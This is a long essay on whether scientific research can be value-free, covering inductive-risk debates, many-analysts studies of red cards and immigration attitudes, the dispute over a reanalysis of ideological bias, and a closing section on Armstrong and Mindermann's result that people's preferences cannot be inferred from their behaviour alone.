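Suppose two councillors have the same evidence that legal advice prevents evictions, and both put the probability of this hypothesis at 0.8. If the council wrongly accepts it, it will waste money on lawyers. If the council wrongly rejects it, some families will lose homes they could have kept. One councillor would take the money from a shelter that saves lives every winter, and thinks wasting it would be nine times as bad as missing a chance to prevent evictions. Her threshold for accepting the hypothesis is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so she should reject it. The other councillor has money to spare and thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad. His threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so he should accept it.

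### Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities

The sociologist might avoid choosing a threshold by telling the councillors that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, without accepting or rejecting it. Each councillor could then apply their own threshold. Jeffrey (1956) recommends this approach in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses.

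Jeffrey imagines that a laboratory has tested a sample of polio vaccine and found no active virus. Whether the whole batch is safe enough to use depends on who will receive it. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the batch is safe is 0.995. If giving monkeys an unsafe batch would be 99 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the vet needs a probability above 0.99, so she should go ahead. If giving children an unsafe batch would be 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the doctor needs a probability above 0.999, so he shouldn't.

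The laboratory can't serve both of them by accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe. If it applied the strictest standard to everyone, the vet would throw away vaccine she could have used. Jeffrey thinks it makes no sense to speak of how bad it would be to accept a scientific law wrongly, because people may rely on the law in countless situations. So scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

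Rudner had already considered this proposal in 1953. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.8, and that accepting this hypothesis requires the same kind of judgment as accepting any other. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities.

Jeffrey's answer is good if a probability is a degree of confidence. A woman who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain doesn't first have to accept the statement "My confidence is 80 per cent." But he admits that his proposal has serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it is very unlike ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how probable they are.

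A scientist who advises a government also has to put her confidence into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for such advisers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66 per cent and "very likely" if it is at least 90 per cent. An author whose estimate wavers around 90 per cent has to choose between the two phrases, and she has a reason to choose "very likely" if she thinks false reassurance would be worse than a false alarm.

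### Choices made before there is a probability

Jeffrey's proposal is also hard to carry out if value judgments have already affected the probability. Douglas points out that scientists have to make judgments before they test a hypothesis, such as whether an experimental run was good, whether to discard a run because of interference, and how to describe what happened. Any of these may be mistaken, and a mistake may affect other people.

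Suppose the sociologist follows 200 evicted families for a year. She finds that 40 are homeless and 100 have homes, but she can't trace the other 60. If she leaves out the missing families, the rate of homelessness is 40 out of 140, or about 29 per cent. The rate is 20 per cent if she assumes that they all found homes, and 50 per cent if she assumes that none did. She can't calculate the probability that evictions usually lead to homelessness until she has decided how to treat the missing families.

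Douglas doesn't think this lets the sociologist choose whichever figure she likes. Douglas distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. A value plays a direct role if it is the researcher's reason for a conclusion, as when she discards the cases that count against her view. Douglas considers this unacceptable when researchers interpret evidence. A value plays an indirect role if it only helps the researcher decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given what would happen if she were wrong. Douglas thinks this is legitimate and often necessary.

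If a sociologist wanted the council to act and therefore assumed that the missing families were homeless, her values would play a direct role. They would play an indirect role if she made the assumption because underestimating homelessness would do more harm than overestimating it. She would publish the same figure of 50 per cent either way, so readers couldn't tell from it which reason she had.

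The difference would appear if she later traced the families and found them all in good homes. Values in an indirect role matter only when the evidence is uncertain, so they would no longer give her a reason to keep the higher figure. If she simply wanted the council to act, she would still have a reason to keep it. Douglas's distinction is therefore a useful rule for an honest researcher, but it gives outsiders little help while the evidence is uncertain.

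Douglas applies the idea to Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which volunteers played prisoners and guards. Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days because the guards had become so abusive. There are two reasons to doubt that it shows prisons inevitably make guards cruel. Zimbardo had apparently told his guards to create a sense of powerlessness, and a later study by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam found less oppressive guards and more assertive prisoners.

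Douglas weighs the consequences of two possible mistakes. If researchers wrongly conclude that prisons determine how people behave, this could weaken people's sense of responsibility and lead a country to abolish its prisons for no good reason. Prisoners could be left in an inhumane system if researchers wrongly reject that conclusion. She decides that the conclusion is premature, and that researchers should say only that social settings influence behaviour without determining it.

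This conclusion is sensible, but a defender of the value-free ideal could reach it without weighing any harmful consequences. The evidence supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one, so a cautious researcher would make only the weaker claim.

### Betz's defence by hedged statements

The philosopher Gregor Betz bases a general defence of the value-free ideal on this kind of caution. He argues that when evidence leaves a claim uncertain, scientists can weaken it until nobody could reasonably doubt it, instead of having to accept or reject the original claim. *To hedge or not to hedge* lists several of his methods, including qualifying a hypothesis, making it conditional on an assumption, and presenting more than one interpretation of ambiguous data.

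The sociologist could write that between 20 and 50 per cent of the families were homeless, depending on what happened to the 60 she couldn't trace. She doesn't have to decide which mistake would be worse or give a precise probability. This is an advantage over Jeffrey's proposal, since scientists often know too little to give a precise probability. Betz takes the IPCC's guidance to its authors as a model. If experts can't agree on a range for a quantity, for example, they can give its order of magnitude. The climate scientist who wavers around 90 per cent can write "likely", which is correct whether the true figure is 88 or 92.

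Critics can reply that Betz's approach still requires value judgments, because even a hedged claim could be false, and how much doubt is reasonable may depend on what is at stake. The formula suggests how strong this objection is. If the probability of a hedged claim is 0.999, a councillor should accept it unless she thinks that wrongly accepting it would be at least 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. People with very different values can therefore accept the same claim. The scientist doesn't need to know exactly what they value, but does have to assume that their values aren't more extreme than that.

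Hedging also makes a claim less informative. If 80 people in a sample of 100 are right-handed, a researcher can be certain that 80 per cent of the sample is right-handed, but Douglas remarks that this is uninteresting. People want to know about everyone else, and a scientist who makes a claim about them risks being wrong. If she claims less, a council may have nothing to act on. How much she should claim depends on what her readers need, and that can bring value judgments back in.

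She could partly avoid this by publishing several statements of different strengths, with the evidence for each. But she would still have to decide which uncertainties to mention, and studies in which several teams analyse the same data show that there can be many.

Later writers have given other reasons for hedging and put limits on what the value-free ideal requires. *To hedge or not to hedge* defends some hedging on political grounds, treating fairness to people with different values as more important than keeping science free of values. It proposes that people should use a scientific claim to justify a public policy only if standards they share support the claim. Scientists should therefore hedge when the unhedged claim depends on standards that are not widely shared. Landlords and tenants might disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating homelessness is worse, which would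 give the sociologist a reason to publish the whole range. This reason for hedging disappears when nearly everyone agrees, for example, that poisoning patients is worse than wasting a batch of medicine.

The philosopher Philippe Stamenkovic proposes a model that combines Betz's hedging with Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between the corpus, which is the claims that scientists accept as true, and the claims that people take as a basis for action. A regulator could then ban a chemical on evidence that is too weak for a toxicology textbook. The ban would rest partly on a judgment about harm, but scientists wouldn't have to accept that the chemical is dangerous. The model deals with Rudner's examples of the drug and the belt buckles, because it allows different standards of evidence for different actions without changing what scientists call established. It helps less with the sociologist with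 60 missing families, because her council has no established findings to consult and may have only her study.

Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a weaker version of the value-free ideal than the one Rudner's opponents defended. In this version, scientists should avoid significant moral and political value judgments "as much as possible" when they make genuinely scientific choices. Rudner's argument doesn't refute this, since a researcher can try to reduce the number of such judgments even if some remain. The sociologist can follow this ideal by publishing the range, the incomes and her definitions. If the council then asks her for a single figure, she will have to choose how to treat the missing families, but she can tell the councillors how she chose.

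## Whether open values make research sounder

Myrdal predicted that researchers would distort their evidence less if they stated their values openly. Defenders of the value-free ideal put more trust in methods that stop values from affecting results. The dispute is partly empirical, because it depends on whether researchers' values shift their results and, if so, whether stating those values openly corrects the shift.

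Research can also become sounder by earning more trust or by becoming more accurate. Suppose the sociologist who studies evictions announces that she sides with the tenants. Landlords may trust her less, even if her figures are as accurate as before. Or the announcement may make her more careful, so that her figures improve. Neither the landlords' trust nor the accuracy of her figures shows whether she is right to side with the tenants.

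### The same data in many hands

Published studies rarely show whether values shift results, because researchers with different values usually also use different data. Some scientists have avoided this problem by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers.

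The organisers expressed each team's answer as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The answers ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant bias in either direction.

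This range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The team that reported 2.93 gave a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66, so it had learned almost nothing. Without the two highest estimates, the range is 0.89 to 1.71. The teams may also have been answering different questions. A team asking whether dark-skinned players are sent off more often shouldn't adjust for the positions they play in, but a team asking whether referees punish them more for the same conduct probably should, since some positions involve more dangerous tackles. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such adjustments.

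Before the teams saw the data, Silberzahn and colleagues asked the team leaders how likely it was that referees were biased. Neither their answers nor the analysts' expertise readily explained the differences in the teams' results. But the answers were factual beliefs, and people who detest racism can disagree about how common it is among referees, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of values.

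Honest analysts can disagree for reasons other than politics. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, describes a project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions. Few people have political views about how to prepare a brain scan, so a critic who finds two studies in conflict can't assume that the researchers' politics explain it.

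### Immigration and support for the welfare state

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) describe a larger project on a subject about which researchers do have political feelings. They gave 73 teams survey data from up to 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for policies such as state pensions and health care. They promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result, so that nobody would gain by finding something striking.

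Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9 per cent were significantly positive. The teams also stated 89 conclusions in words, as some gave separate ones for different measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that it could not be tested with these data.

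The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, which is a question about values, and whether they believed the hypothesis. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between these answers and the results. All the measured characteristics of the researchers, including expertise, explained at most 1.2 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The catalogued design choices explained another 2.6 per cent, and 95.2 per cent remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attribute this unexplained variation to a multitude of small decisions, many of which analysts make without noticing.

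The sociologist Per Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, offers a simple explanation for part of the mystery. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from housing to health care, so the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. People might well respond to immigration by turning against housing subsidies but not against pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify their hypotheses carefully. They say they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which social scientists have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test. This is a reasonable aim, but if two teams measured different things, their estimates could differ without either being wrong.

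### Whether the researchers' politics mattered after all

Breznau later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different conclusion. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they argue that the original analysis hid the influence of the researchers' views by comparing teams with different views while holding their design choices constant. A researcher's views would affect her estimate mainly through her design choices, so this was like asking whether smoking shortens people's lives by comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs.

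They therefore left the design choices out of the comparison and sorted the teams by their members' answers about immigration law, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if even one member answered 1 or 2. In the table, a negative estimate means that immigration reduces support for social policy. The adjusted figures account for team size, experience and academic discipline. The referee scores come from other participants, who rated descriptions of each team's method without seeing its results.

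| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average referee score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | (baseline) | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The averages are in the order one would expect if the researchers' politics had influenced them. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is only 0.033 before adjustment but 0.085 after. For comparison, the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates are 0.123 apart.

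Borjas and Breznau trace 68 per cent of the adjusted gap to combinations of five design choices. For example, a team could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by annual net migration, and could use every country in the survey or only some. A researcher could defend any of these choices, and a reader who looked at one team's choices would have no reason to suspect bias.

The 68 per cent is a share of the gap between two groups of teams, not of the differences among all the estimates. The main statistical models, which include discipline, experience and team size as well as views on immigration, explain only 6 to 7 per cent of those differences. So even on the figures that most favour the idea that politics matters, researchers with similar politics disagreed a great deal.

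Borjas and Breznau acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The project wasn't designed to test for political bias, the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. They call the findings exploratory and say the effect could be anywhere from small to large.

### The dispute over the reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but think they mean nothing. They object mainly to the adjustment for discipline. If only one team falls into a category, such as a particular mixture of sociologists and economists, the adjustment fits that team's average exactly, and the team can no longer affect the estimated influence of politics. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this in effect removed 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted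 the hypothesis. When they recode the disciplines so that these teams count, the influence of politics is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears when they construct and weight the estimates as in the 2022 paper.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics, reports their further argument that the link between politics and results is close to zero until one adjusts for discipline. Statisticians are wary of effects that appear only after an adjustment. The critics also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in three, Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two very similar ones.

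In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reply that the accusation of a coding error is false and that nothing in the comment requires them to correct their conclusions. They had already run 883 versions and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, though by a lenient standard of significance. So two pairs of researchers have analysed the same data, tried many alternatives, and reached opposite conclusions, much as the original teams did.

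The critics have the better case on the main point. An effect that depends on how one classifies four teams out of 71 was never well established, whether or not the original classification was a mistake. As Borjas and Breznau point out, disciplines differ in both their methods and their politics, which is a reason to adjust for discipline. But this doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the effect larger. That would require the disciplines with the most pro-immigration researchers to favour methods that produce more negative estimates, and Borjas and Breznau would need to show why they do.

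But the blog post overstates the critics' case when it suggests that the data show no bias. With so few anti-immigration teams, the project could easily have missed a moderate effect. The measure of bias may also be wrong for some researchers. One reader of the post says that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. Such a researcher would welcome a negative estimate, but in Borjas and Breznau's analysis it would count as evidence that he had resisted his bias.

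Projects like this can't detect every influence of values, either. The organisers chose the question and supplied most of the data, so the researchers' values could affect only the analysis. A value that all the researchers shared would also go undetected, because it would push every estimate the same way. Nearly half the participants gave one of the two most pro-immigration answers, nobody gave the most restrictive one, and fewer than 8 per cent gave either of the next two. If most of them also shared an assumption about what counts as support for the welfare state, comparing their estimates would not reveal it.

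There is better evidence that politics affects how researchers judge other people's work. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. All the reviewers read the same account of the method, but the activists had either higher or lower well-being than other students, depending on the version. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. A 2022 study found a similar bias among Norwegian researchers who evaluated an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, report clear evidence of ideological bias, as well as a bias towards authority, from a randomised experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Because the researchers in these experiments varied the conclusion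 or other details at random, they can be surer of the cause than Borjas and Breznau can. But the participants were judging finished work, and people who judge unfairly may still analyse their own data well.

### How readers respond to declared values

Some researchers have proposed that scientists routinely declare their values. *Confirmation bias and quantitative approach in psychiatry*, an opinion piece, considers whether scientists should declare ideological interests as they already declare financial ones. It notes that the French health authority's definition of a competing interest includes intellectual ties, such as defending a school of thought.

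Experiments have tested how such declarations affect readers. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in Environmental Research*, had people read statements by an imaginary scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. In some versions he said he gave priority to public health, in others he said he gave priority to economic growth, and in others he didn't mention his values. His view of the chemical's risks also varied. Acknowledging a value tended to make him less credible, but the effect depended on whether readers shared the value, whether his conclusion went against it, and whether he recommended a policy.

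Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science*, repeated part of this work with new participants, who trusted a scientist who cared about public health more than one who cared about economic growth. Part of the effect of declaring a value therefore comes from which value it is, not from the scientist's openness.

These experiments measure trust. They can't show whether readers were right to change their minds, because the scientist was imaginary and there was no research to judge. Some of the readers' reactions seem sensible. A scientist who favours industry and still concludes that a chemical is dangerous has shown some sign of following the evidence. Trusting a scientist because one shares her values is riskier, since one is less likely to notice if those values have led her to a wrong conclusion.

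The experiments also reveal a practical problem for Myrdal. If some values make a scientist less credible, scientists who hold them have a reason to keep quiet or to claim more popular ones. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some researchers in their own data who wanted tougher immigration laws called themselves moderate because they knew the organisers would see their answers. If researchers soften their views when only a few colleagues will see them, they are even less likely to be frank in a declaration printed at the front of a book.

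### Whether declarations would improve accuracy

None of these studies tested Myrdal's prediction directly. That would require asking a random half of the researchers to publish their values and checking whether their results were more accurate than the others'. The organisers of the immigration project asked everyone their question about immigration law and kept the answers confidential. The true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state is also unknown, so the project measured how much the teams disagreed, not how accurate they were. A better test would use artificial data for which the experimenters had fixed the right answer in advance.

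The existing figures suggest how much a reader could gain from a declaration. If Borjas and Breznau are right, a reader who learns that an estimate comes from a pro-immigration team could subtract 0.027, the average difference between such teams and moderate ones. But this is only about a fifth of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates, so most of his uncertainty would remain. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, he has no reason to subtract anything, and would do better to ask the team for its data and see whether the result changes when he measures immigration differently.

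### Preregistration, blinding and rivals who work together

Defenders of the value-free ideal can point to remedies that don't require a researcher to know her own values. One is preregistration, where she files her plan of analysis before she sees the results. She then can't try ten analyses and publish only the one she likes. This guards against both political bias and the more ordinary wish to find something publishable.

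The immigration project shows the limits of preregistration. Breznau and colleagues required each team to submit its plan before running its models, and the results still varied widely. A plan stops a researcher from choosing among results, but she still has to choose the plan. The teams had also already worked with some of the data, because their first task was to reproduce an earlier study that had found no effect. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop searching once they find a result that makes an appealing story, but they have no record of what the teams tried along the way.

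Researchers can also use blinding, which means hiding information that might sway a judgment until the judgment has been made. In a blinded analysis, an assistant might shuffle the labels on the data so that the analyst can settle her method without knowing which side it favours. The football project used a simpler form, in which the two people who rated the players' skin tone from photographs did not know what the research was about. Their ratings agreed closely. The teams later reviewed each other's methods without seeing the results, which should prevent the kind of favouritism that the psychologists showed towards the student activists.

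Reviewers who can't see the results may still be biased towards familiar methods. In the immigration project, reviewers gave moderate teams the highest scores, which Borjas and Breznau take as a sign that strong political views lower the quality of research. But they concede that the moderates may simply have used more conventional methods, and that an unconventional method may be closer to the truth. Myrdal had warned about bias in a field's conventions, and blinding reviewers to the results doesn't protect against it.

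In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and try to agree beforehand on what would count against each of them. In one well-known case, Kahneman and Deaton had found in 2010 that emotional well-being levels off as income rises, but the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a third party, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers, 2023). They found that well-being levelled off only among the least happy people. They also agreed that the 2010 study had misled people because its questions could not distinguish well between degrees of happiness, so it had really measured unhappiness.

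This is an improvement in accuracy that neither man had managed alone. One success doesn't show that the method usually works, and rivals who agree to cooperate may be more open-minded than most. But there is a general reason to expect the method to help. *How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science* argues that a result the same team keeps finding may come from a bias the team doesn't know it has, whereas a result that people with different biases also find is more likely to be robust. Nagel had made much the same argument for criticism between researchers with different values.

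The sociologist who couldn't trace 60 of her 200 evicted families could use any of these methods. Preregistration would commit her to a way of counting the missing families before she knew how many there were, but her choice still wouldn't be neutral, since she can foresee that counting them as homeless will raise the figure. Blinding would fail for the same reason. If she stated that she sides with tenants, her readers would be warned but wouldn't know how far to correct her figure. If she settled the rule in advance with an economist who sides with landlords, neither could bias it without the other's consent. They might well agree to publish the whole range, as Betz recommends.

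A researcher has to be open about her sympathies to find a suitable opponent, so Myrdal's advice is useful here. It works because it lets someone with a reason to look for her mistakes do so. Auspurg, Brüderl, Borjas and Breznau could try the same thing, but so far they have answered each other in separate papers. They would need new data for a fair test, because they all now know which classification of disciplines produces which result.

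### Whether the values themselves are sound

Nobody in these studies examined whether the researchers' values were sound. The immigration project recorded whether its researchers wanted tougher immigration laws, but not why. Even if pro-immigration teams turned out to be the most accurate, it wouldn't follow that governments should relax their laws.

A well-designed collaboration could also begin to examine the values that Myrdal only asked researchers to declare. Two researchers who disagree about immigration law could each say beforehand whether any result would change their minds. If none would, they can discuss the values they disagree about instead of arguing about the survey data.

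## Whether an AI system can learn what people value from behaviour alone

The researchers in those experiments all brought their own values to the data. A machine might seem to need no values if it could work out what people want by watching what they do, because its designers would then never have to decide what is good.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed machines that predict which life each person would prefer and treat these predictions as highly uncertain. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) in which he denies wanting to install "a single, idealized value system of my own design". In principle, he says, a machine could learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. By "value" he means how desirable someone finds anything at all, including a pizza,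 so he would rather speak of preferences. Like Weber's historian, the machine would report what people value without endorsing it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical problem of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates it to revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices show what they prefer. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones.

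*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how assuming that people choose well can mislead. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A machine built on that assumption might infer that she likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. The better explanation is that she misjudged how long the work would take, as people often do.

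### Four explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could work out from behaviour both what people want and how they go wrong. They use three terms:

- A policy is a rule that specifies what a person does in every situation.
- A reward function is a numerical statement of how much she values each action in each situation, here on a scale from −1 to 1.
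- A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. It includes all her biases and mistakes.

A planner *p* maps a reward function *R* to a policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer wants to know *R* but can see at most π.

Suppose a woman always takes cake when a café offers her cake or salad. The table gives four explanations for her choice. The last two columns show how much she would lose, compared with getting the dish she values more, if an assistant chose each dish for her.

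| How she chooses | Value of cake | Value of salad | Loss if served cake | Loss if served salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the dish she values more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| She takes the dish she values less | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She takes cake from habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temptation adds 0.7 to cake, and she takes the higher total | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last row, cake beats salad with a total of 1.1, although she values salad more. All four explanations predict that she will take cake, but the right way to help her depends on which one is true. If she likes cake, the assistant should serve it. If she always takes the dish she values less, or gives in to temptation, it should serve salad and perhaps keep the cake out of sight. If she acts from habit and values neither dish, it doesn't matter what the assistant serves.

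More observation does not settle the matter. If she chooses salad whenever she has to order a day ahead, this suggests that she gives in to temptation at the counter. But an observer who thinks she always takes what she values more can reply that she values salad more when she orders ahead and cake more when she orders on the spot. He can keep changing the reward function he attributes to her to fit whatever she does next.

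### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. They also prove that for every planner that can produce π, there is a reward function from which it produces π.

To prove the first part, let *p* be the planner that produces π from every reward function, like the woman who takes cake from habit. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R*. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it does so from some reward function.

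The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help him. The problem is also worse than some more familiar ones. If we add 5 to the value of every dish, or double every value, the woman's order of preference stays the same, and the assistant should still serve the same dish. But if we don't know how she chooses, her order of preference could be anything.

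The second result concerns regret, which is the reward a person could have had under the best policy minus the reward she actually gets. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if an assistant knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

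To see why, take any reward function *R* and its negative, −*R*, which reverses every value. Let *V*(σ) be the total reward that the assistant's policy σ can expect under *R*. The policy's regret is max *V* − *V*(σ) if the true reward function is *R*, and *V*(σ) − min *V* if it is −*R*. The two regrets add up to max *V* − min *V*, which doesn't depend on σ, so at least one of them is at least half that sum. Choosing the *R* with the largest difference between the best and worst policies gives the limit.

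In the café, the worst possible regret for one meal is 2, which occurs if the assistant serves a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. But this guarantee only covers the worst case. Anyone with good reason to think the woman likes cake should serve cake instead of tossing a coin, though we still have to explain where that reason could come from.

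### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The planner that always leads to cake seems contrived, so an observer might hope to rule it out by the same rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy together determine that policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One has a planner that always follows the policy and a reward function that is always zero. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Either pair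 can be described by adding a few instructions to the program for the policy.

They also show that reversing both parts of any pair that fits the behaviour gives another pair that fits it. For example, a woman who takes cake could like cake and take what she values more, or hate cake and take what she values less. The second description is about as short as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

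Armstrong and Mindermann call their results about simplicity "semi-formal". The proofs apply only to programming languages in which steps such as reversing a reward function are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour will be much more complex than the absurd ones, partly because the sensible explanation would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

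A critic can reply that this shows the sensible explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the others. The policy is also very complicated. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a woman's behaviour works by calculating what she really values and then how she really chooses. The sensible explanation would then be as short as any. Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled this out.

But even if the critic is right, the reversed explanation is still almost as short. He might say that physics has the same problem, since anyone can add two minus signs that cancel out to a good theory, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless there. But an engineer who used the altered theory would still build the same bridge, while an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would serve the woman the wrong dish.

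### Whether the missing assumption is ethical or psychological

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of the is–ought gap, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought".

This seems to be a mistake. "She values salad more than cake" reports a woman's values without endorsing them. A nutritionist who thinks the woman should eat neither could still agree that the sentence is true. So the theorem describes a gap between facts about how she behaves and facts about what she values.

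Gaps of this kind are common. If a bathroom scale shows 70 kilos, the person on it may weigh 70, or she may weigh 68 and the scale adds two. Nobody can deduce her weight from the reading alone, but the missing premise is about the scale, not about what she ought to weigh. In the café, the missing premise is about how the woman chooses, which looks like a question for psychologists. Skalse and Abate similarly say that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

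An example in an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper supports this view. Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action. But if we could follow the calculation in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. We would first have to know what each part of the calculation referred to, which is hard to establish for a human brain. Still, this is a problem of evidence, and solving it wouldn't require deciding which aim Alice ought to have.

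The comparison with the scale is imperfect because an engineer can test a scale with a known weight, but nobody can give the woman in the café a known value and see how she acts on it. She can tell us that she prefers salad, but what she says is also behaviour. To rely on it, we have to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind.

Temptation is a harder case. Suppose neuroscientists found that the sight of cake adds 0.7 to the value a person acts on, and that the effect disappears when the cake is out of sight. They would still have to decide whether the 0.7 is part of what she values or interferes with it. Someone who calls it interference can point out that she always regrets the cake afterwards. Someone else can ask why her regret should count for more than her appetite. They might agree on every fact about her brain and still disagree, because deciding which of her conflicting wants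 should count is a value judgment. A psychologist can avoid that judgment by reporting both wants, but an assistant that can serve only one dish has to make it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions", because they include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational. Whether a reward function is likely is a factual question, but whether a choice is rational may not be, since calling a choice irrational is usually a criticism. They mention a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. This shows that such judgments are unstable, but not that they are value judgments, since people also disagree and change their minds about facts, as Weber pointed out.

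*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), a follow-up to the earlier paper, gives examples of both factual claims and value judgments. The claim that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry is psychology. The claim that moral values matter more than tastes is a value judgment if the designers decide it for everyone, but if the machine assumes it only about people who rank their own values that way, it is a fact about them. The woman in the café may likewise have a view about whether her appetite should count. If she does, a designer who follows it doesn't have to judge between cake and salad, but he does have to decide that her considered view has more authority than her impulses.

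### Davidson's principle of charity

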